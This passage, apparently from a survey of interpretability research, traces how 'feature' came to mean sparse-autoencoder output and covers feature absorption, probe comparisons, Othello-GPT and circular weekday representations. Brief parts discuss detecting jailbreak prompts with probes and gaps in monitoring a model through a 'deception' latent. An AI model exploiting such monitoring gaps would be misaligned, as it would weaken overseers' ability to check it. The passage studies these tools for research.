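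Tests on real networks were much harder, because showing that a layer has more features than dimensions requires knowing its features. Lecomte and colleagues suggested an experiment that could avoid this problem. A researcher would copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training. If each copy came to specialise in one of the meanings, the procedure would be a way to remove incidental polysemanticity. But this result would not clearly distinguish incidental polysemanticity from superposition, because a network in superposition might also use the extra neuron.

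In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues set the goal of listing all of a model's features, partly to rule out dangerous ones. They called any method that could do this a solution to superposition, and proposed training networks without superposition, searching an ordinary network for its feature directions after training, or combining the two. Researchers took up the search in earnest in 2023 with sparse autoencoders, before anyone had established how much of the polysemanticity in real networks came from superposition.

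The order made practical sense, because a method that finds directions may be useful whatever made the neurons polysemantic. It would also work on the cats and cars at (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its success is poor evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition. In November 2026 they still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

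## Features as the output of sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

A probe finds a direction only for a concept that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no concepts chosen in advance, learns a set of directions from which it can rebuild a layer's activations using only a few at a time. This problem is called dictionary learning, and it also has roots in the study of vision. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a code with few active elements could account for the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Earlier researchers had tried dictionary learning on language models, but two papers from late 2023 made it popular, and "feature" soon came to mean whatever the autoencoder returned.

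### Encoder, decoder and loss

Researchers first run a language model on a large amount of text and save the activations of one layer. They then train the autoencoder, a separate small network, on those activations while the language model stays fixed. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, f, with one number per latent. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

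f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The left-hand term is the error in reconstructing the model's activations. The right-hand term penalises the latents' activity, so most latents are zero for any given input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training holds every direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening their directions to compensate.

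Suppose a layer has the activations (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 3 and 4, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone, with an activation of 5. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single latent. Training therefore favours the single latent, whether or not the language model uses (0.6, 0.8) as a unit.

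Some later designs limit activity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

### How "feature" came to mean a unit of the tool

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, distinguished two senses of "feature". They assumed that a network has unknown "ground truth" features, and they called the autoencoder's directions "dictionary features". They hoped that every ground truth feature would closely match a dictionary feature.

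A month later, in October 2023, a group at Anthropic published a larger study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The group had first tried to train networks without superposition, an option proposed in the toy models paper. They gave up because neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. To explain why, they gave the example of a neuron that is either on or off, in a model that has to predict the next token from four equally common features, A to D. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron is better even without superposition.

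Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. They introduced features as a basic set of meaningful directions from which a network could build more complex ones, but then used "feature activations" to mean the output of the encoder. They said they were agnostic about whether networks are really made of features, but also conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be as large as necessary.

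In the dictionary they studied most, 168 of the 4,096 "features" never activated on 100 million examples, so a feature in this sense could represent nothing at all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training, so it is not a count of what the model represents. Still, some of the latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the autoencoders had trained only on text, and the researchers could use them to steer the model's behaviour.

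### How researchers scored the latents

Bricken and colleagues made their most detailed case with a few latents that are easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent, and 98% of those that activate it most strongly. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because the autoencoder's training does not use the model's output. No single neuron matched this latent. The one with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

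To find out whether such latents were typical, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, because the top examples alone can make a polysemantic neuron seem to respond to only one thing. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", and 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis.

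Large dictionaries need automated scoring. In a method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a language model reads passages that activate a latent, writes a description of it, and uses the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was described as activating on words beginning with "w", and the one that scored −0.11 on "actions performed by a subject or object".

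Cunningham and colleagues compared average scores for 150 latents with those for neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods. The dictionary had twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions. The latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but barely higher in the final layer. The researchers suggested that later layers might represent more complex things, or things that are easier to recognise from their effects on the output.

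A high score means that a description predicts when a latent is active, but it doesn't measure how much of the layer the latents cover. Bricken and colleagues estimated coverage by replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would need many more latents.

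Some features are too rare for autoencoders to recover, and Olah later compared them to dark matter. They are a problem for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features and rule out the dangerous ones. Templeton and colleagues found that a large dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Both dictionaries came from the same model, so the lack of those latents in the smaller one did not show whether the model represented the elements.

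### Why some researchers say "latent"

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as a learned feature of the autoencoder "rather than a feature of the data". If one word covered both, "the model has no feature for helium" could mean either that the model does not represent helium or that the autoencoder has no latent for it. The separate word also lets researchers report a latent's mistakes. They can write that the feature "starts with S" is present but its latent is inactive, which would be a contradiction if the latent were the feature.

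Cunningham and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in 2023 with "network features" and "dictionary features", so the new word "latent" wasn't strictly necessary. It also hasn't replaced "feature". Leask and colleagues describe some latents as "features in a larger SAE" in their own glossary, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses "latent features", "features" and "latent" for the same units within a few lines.

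### Are the latents the network's own units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They tested completeness by moving latents from one autoencoder to another, mainly using eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. If adding a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller one was missing some information. If the error rises, the smaller one already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

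Adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one usually improved reconstruction when their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary. In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size.

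Besides adding latents that the smaller dictionaries lacked, the larger ones split some latents into several and appeared to merge others. Bricken and colleagues had found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues also found latents that each resembled several latents in a smaller dictionary, as if the larger autoencoder had merged them.

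Merging features can lower the penalty on activity. In the network of red and blue eggs and cubes, the activations for a red cube are (1, 1). An autoencoder with four latents could have one each for red, blue, egg and cube. A red cube would then activate two latents by 1 each, for a total of 2. If the autoencoder instead had one latent for each kind of object, a red cube would activate only the red-cube latent, by √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every object exactly, but the second has the lower penalty. The autoencoder would therefore learn a latent for each of the four kinds of object, even if later layers used colour and shape separately.

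To look for merged latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

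This is good evidence that many latents share interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Some of the remaining variance could be specific to Einstein.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, had found a more troublesome kind of merging. They built a toy dataset with four known features, whose directions were at right angles to each other, and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions. As with the red cube, the sparsity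 penalty is lower when one merged latent fires than when two separate ones do. They call this "feature absorption".

They looked for the same effect in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive for the word "short", and a latent for "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the letter. The ablation no longer had a significant effect if the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe beforehand.

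So the model represented and used the initial S even though the latent that seemed to track it did not activate. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Someone monitoring a model with a "deception" latent would have to worry about similar gaps, which the latent's top examples wouldn't reveal.

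Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an autoencoder's latents depend on its random starting weights. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only those weights. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

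The overlap between dictionaries shrank as they grew, although longer training increased it. If each dictionary contained part of one fixed list of features, larger ones should have contained more of the list and overlapped more. Many latents that appeared in only one dictionary had accurate descriptions, so they were not all noise. Autoencoders with the ReLU and activity penalty overlapped more than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries had reported over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

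Bricken and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2023 by comparing latents from two transformers trained with different random seeds. For each latent from one, they found the latent from the other with the most similar activations. The median correlation between these pairs was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But this procedure can match many latents to the same one, and a correlation of 0.72 allows substantial differences. The stricter test was possible in 2023, since it needs only a second training run and a standard matching algorithm.

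### Autoencoders on random networks

If an autoencoder finds features that a model has learned, it should do worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several randomised versions of it. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. The language model then judged whether the words highlighted in a passage matched a description.

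In many settings, especially in the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. An untrained network still gives the word "the" a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for "the" that is very easy to describe.

Most latents in the random networks responded to one word or a few, while latents in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores did not reflect this difference, so the experiment undermines the scores more than the autoencoders.

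Heap and colleagues published their comparison of trained and random networks in January 2025, 16 months after Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Language researchers had compared probes on trained and random vectors since 2018, and Bricken and colleagues had included a random network, with shuffled weights, in their original paper. Many of that network's latents responded to single words, but few of the others made sense. According to Heap and colleagues, the automated scores in Bricken and colleagues' paper also separated the trained and random networks. But Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in small models. Someone could have run the test on larger models in 2023, since the Pythia models and automated scoring were both public by then, though cheaper scoring methods arrived only in 2024.

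### Autoencoders against simple probes

A network's true features are unknown, so researchers also asked whether autoencoders help with tasks people already care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly, including logistic regression, the standard linear probe.

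The researchers expected latents to help most when the data were poor, because a probe using a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They tested this with as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 5% to 95%, and up to half the labels wrong. To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who chooses whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. With wrong labels, the validation data would be unreliable, so there they compared two probes directly. Adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options did not meaningfully improve the results. With plentiful, clean data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

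The autoencoder probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in a different language from the one used in training. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Removing the less relevant latents helped a little.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 on detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on one collection of prompts and tested them on others containing new jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training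 the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and it too did significantly worse on new prompts. The autoencoder had therefore lost some of the relevant information. A poor choice of latents can't explain the result, because this probe could use any direction. They acknowledged that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. Still, they made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

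*AxBench* (2025) compared autoencoders with simple methods for steering models, and the simple methods did better there too. This result has held up less well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name the latents, and came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. This suggests that part of the problem in 2025 was the choice of latents. But the improvement required labels, and the main attraction of autoencoders is that they work without them.

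*AxBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues' study appeared 16 and 17 months, respectively, after Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Linear probes were already old in 2023, and anyone could have tried the comparison on a small model that year. For larger models, researchers outside the big companies mostly had to wait for Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in August 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues' study, which used Gemma Scope, appeared six months later, so a lack of tools explains much of the delay.

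The definition of "feature" probably explains some of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues had included baselines from the start, but these were other ways of dividing up activations, and the main question was which method produced the most interpretable units. That question is natural if a feature is defined as an interpretable unit. Other studies concentrated on how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the study of 113 tasks, warns that this accuracy may be a poor guide to usefulness.

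### Each design assumes a shape

Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2025 that each type of autoencoder can find only concepts of the shape its design assumes. For example, suppose a layer represents cold as (−2, 1), mild as (0, 1) and hot as (2, 1). Before the ReLU, a latent's value at mild is the average of its values at cold and hot, because mild lies halfway between them. A latent that is active for mild must therefore also be active for cold or hot, so no ReLU latent can represent mild alone.

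Unlike the ReLU version, a TopK autoencoder that keeps one latent per input can have a latent for mild weather. Suppose it has three latents, with directions that point towards the three points. At mild, the latent for (0, 1) has a value of 1 and the other two have about 0.45, so only the mild latent stays active. Similarly, only the cold latent stays active at cold, and only the hot latent at hot. The network's activations are the same whichever autoencoder is used, but a researcher who used only the ReLU version might wrongly conclude that the network has no concept of mild weather.

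### Discovery, and use in 2026

The negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers had already named. Kenny Peng and colleagues defended autoencoders on this ground in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Someone with labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe directly, and has little reason to hope that an autoencoder learned the same distinction. But training a probe requires knowing what to look for, while an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody was looking for. The base64 latents are a good example, since nobody at Anthropic had thought to ask whether a one-layer model distinguishes base64 that encodes ordinary text.

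Smith and colleagues also found autoencoders useful for finding flaws in datasets. The latents showed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. They fixed the data before running their comparison. Even for this task, autoencoders may not be better than other methods, because Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar flaws with simpler ones.

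Anthropic still investigates its models with autoencoders, whose units it still calls features. According to the June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important active features, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. But an ordinary autoencoder processes one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of which represent syntax or particular words.

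One experiment in that issue averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one conversation, a model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The ordinary autoencoder's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new one's strongest latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judging which set of latents described a turn more completely chose the averaged set 77% of the time. The averaged latents were worse for picking out a turn from among ten, at 74% against 95% for the ordinary latents, because averaging loses the specific words.

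Researchers can know what activates a unit without knowing what it does. They had met this problem before with neurons, and the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* took it up for units from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Two of these units responded to the word "green" in similar contexts, and both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second did not change it. But when the researchers asked for the code that web pages use for green, suppressing the second unit made the model give the code for blue.

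## Whether every feature is a single direction, 2022 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes identify directions, so they suit a network only if it represents features as directions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues assumed that networks represent features this way, and called this the linear representation hypothesis. A month later, a network trained on a board game seemed to be a counterexample.

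### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The model learned to predict a legal next move from a list of earlier moves, without being shown the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

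To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer, compared with 26.7% at best for an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer, got as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. When they adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board, which showed that it used the representation.

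About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but got the colour of discs right only half the time would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The error rate Li and colleagues found for linear probes was close to this.

The model did represent the discs linearly, but not by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. They reported these results for the same model:

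| Probe | Labels | Lowest error rate in any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0 |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4 |

A small example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one number in the layer, m, is 1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and another, t, is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

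| Disc | Player to move | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |

A cut-off on m separates "mine" from "yours", but no straight line separates black from white, because each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square. The colour is the product m × t, which a probe needs a hidden layer to compute. Nanda suspected that the earlier non-linear probe had computed something like this product. In support, a linear probe trained only on positions with the same player to move identified the colours almost perfectly.

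Nanda and colleagues then changed discs on the model's internal board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. They counted as errors any illegal moves that the model predicted for the altered board and any legal moves that it missed. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 under Li and colleagues' more complicated method and 2.72 with no intervention. Late in the game, however, the model often found the legal moves before the layer where a probe could read the whole board, so it may also use shortcuts that don't require the whole board.

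The relabelling needed no new tool, and Nanda did the main work in about 20 hours. The linear representation hypothesis gave him a reason to look for a simpler representation underneath the non-linear one. By Nanda's account, Olah had predicted such a representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a truly non-linear one. The prediction could have failed, so its success is evidence for the hypothesis. But Nanda found the right labels by noticing neurons that fired on every other move, a clue that did not come from the hypothesis.

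Later studies extended the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels worked even on a one-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

The episode also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, since a researcher can blame any failed linear probe on the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. In Othello, the interventions and the symmetry of the rules support the new labels independently of the probe. Without such support, relabelling until a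 linear probe succeeds would be weak evidence for the hypothesis.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

A probe reads a concept and an intervention changes it, and the same direction need not do both. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings of "linear representation":

- **Subspace:** differences such as queen − king and woman − man lie along one line.
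- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

They worked out how the three are related in a language model's final layer. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and it has a vector γ for each word it could produce next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

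If the differences for all such pairs point in the same direction, that direction measures gender for every pair, so the subspace meaning implies the measurement meaning.

Changing a concept can require a different direction from the one used to read it, because the change should not affect other concepts. Suppose the direction for reading gender, from male to female, is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of a female word by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of a French word by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the log-odds of a female word by 0.8 and does not change the log-odds of a French word, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

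Park and colleagues proved that the two coincide under a different measure of angles, in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They replaced ordinary angles because training does not determine them. Doubling the first number of every γ and halving the first number of every λ changes the angles but not the model's outputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

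In experiments on Llama 2, Park and colleagues found directions for various concepts. The right angles they reported are weaker evidence, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such angles appear practically everywhere, even between concepts that should not have them. The theory is also limited to the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

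Park and colleagues considered only concepts with two values, such as male and female. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. It represented categories as polytopes (shapes with flat sides, such as triangles). By then, other researchers had found concepts that seemed to require a curve to represent them.

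### The circle of weekdays

Any two features can be paired and called a two-dimensional feature, so a claim that some features need two dimensions requires a test of when a pair is really one thing. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed one. They define a d-dimensional feature f as a function that gives d numbers for some set of inputs. It is reducible if a rotation R and a shift c split it into two parts,

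Rf + c = (a, b)

that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two sets of cases that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own axis.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible.

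The plane containing the red and blue eggs and cubes is reducible. If the four kinds are equally common, knowing whether an object is red does not help predict whether it is a cube, so the plane splits into redness and cubeness. But it also splits along the slanted axes, because red cubes and blue eggs lie on one axis and blue cubes and red eggs lie on the other. The plane is therefore not a single unit under this definition, but the definition does not determine which description is correct.

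Weekdays are different if they lie on a circle. With Monday as day 0, day k is at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first number is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two numbers are not independent, and rotating the axes does not make them independent. No line passes through more than two of the seven points. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues scored how close a feature came to meeting each condition.

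Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. Because of the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many latents that have similar directions, instead of two that are active together. They therefore grouped latents by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. These three groups ranked among the 30 most irreducible of 1,000. Mistral 7B, a more capable open model, also had circles for weekdays and months.

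A search for single directions could easily miss this structure. Along the direction (1, 0), Monday has a value of 1 and its neighbours have 0.62, so a detector with a cut-off at 0.8 picks out Monday and no other day. Seven such detectors, one for each day, would look like seven separate features, and none would show that the days form a circle.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered 8. GPT-2 also has a circle, so a model can have one without being able to do arithmetic with it.

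They fitted a linear map from the activations to the circle, then moved the day's point. For example, if the prompt asks for the day two days after Monday, moving Monday's point to Friday should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts, so the model could not get the original day from elsewhere. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, moving the point shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the angle encoded the day.

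The plane that the autoencoder had found also worked. In layer 8, where Engels and colleagues had fitted both planes, it was slightly less effective than the plane fitted directly to the labelled days. They measured the average gap between the scores for the old and new answers, where a lower number means a stronger shift to the new answer. The gap was −2.01 for the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 for the other. But when they reused the planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's gave −2.32 and the other gave 0.03. They took this as a hint that the autoencoder had found something more robust.

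These interventions show that the plane matters, but not that it holds one feature rather than two. They set both coordinates at once, which would also work if the model had two one-dimensional features that always occurred together. The case for one feature rests on the statistical definition. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this definition does not involve interventions. They also did not know why they had found so few interpretable examples.

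Researchers knew about circles before 2024, having found them in 2022 in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as the days of the week do. Finding them in a language model didn't require an autoencoder, since a plot of the two main directions of variation showed the circle in many layers of Mistral and Llama. The habit of looking for single directions probably delayed the search, but the vocabulary was at most part of the reason. The interventions also needed an open model that could do the arithmetic, and GPT-2 could not.

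### What "linear" came to mean

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, had a blunter title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. That version took the linear representation hypothesis to mean that all representations are one-dimensional lines, a fair reading of what Elhage and colleagues had written.

Olah replied in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, calling the 2022 definition confusing because it combined two claims. One was that features are one-dimensional. The other was that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah considered much more important and defined by two properties:

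- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, the layer's activations are the sum of their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** when a feature is twice as strong, its vector is twice as long and points the same way.

Olah kept the word "linear" for these two properties but no longer required a feature to be one-dimensional. A circular feature, such as the days of the week, can have both properties. Weak and strong representations of Monday lie at different distances along one ray from the origin, and those of Tuesday lie along another. Engels and colleagues had noticed something similar in GPT-2, where the circles grew with the feature's intensity, so the whole shape resembled a cone.

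On this account, a probe for Monday still finds a direction, which is Monday's ray. But a circle has infinitely many rays, and Olah noted that none of them is privileged. If each ray counted as a feature, a model would have infinitely many features.

Olah also admitted that the group had promised in 2022 to explain how its definition extended to multidimensional features, but "failed to publish the appendix on this". So the group had thought of such features before anyone presented them as counterexamples. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also speculated about features that form curved surfaces, or manifolds. This supports the view that Olah was clarifying the hypothesis. However, readers had only the published definition, which used the word "directions". Olah changed it two months after a counterexample appeared, and under the new definition the counterexample fit the hypothesis.

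For Anthropic's own research, the change was mostly a clarification. Olah argued that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, while a failure of addition or scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board". But the change weakened the hypothesis that other researchers had been citing. Its claim that every feature has one dimension had been specific enough to test and now looked false, though the revised version still rules some possibilities out.

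The exchange led Engels and colleagues to change their title and specify that they disputed only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Olah had suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour treating weekdays as one continuous feature. The final version of the paper reports a similar test, in which Mistral placed "very early on Monday" nearer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday.

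Olah also considered requiring that a linear function be able to read a feature's intensity with little noise, but was not sure that this belonged in the definition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat this as a separate claim, distinguishing linear representation, in which a layer adds up feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear decoder can recover the features. If only k of m features are active at a time, a non-linear decoder can recover them from on the order of k log(m/k) neurons, but a linear decoder may not be able to.

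### A code that depends on length

Under the revised definition, lengthening a vector makes its feature stronger but does not change the feature's meaning. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues found networks for which this does not hold. They trained gated recurrent units, a type of recurrent network, to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks recorded each token's position by the length of its vector rather than by its direction.

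A one-number version shows how such a code works. Suppose each of two tokens is either 1 or −1, and the network stores h = 2s₁ + s₂, where s₁ is the first token and s₂ the second. The four possible sequences give these values:

| First token | Second token | h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 |

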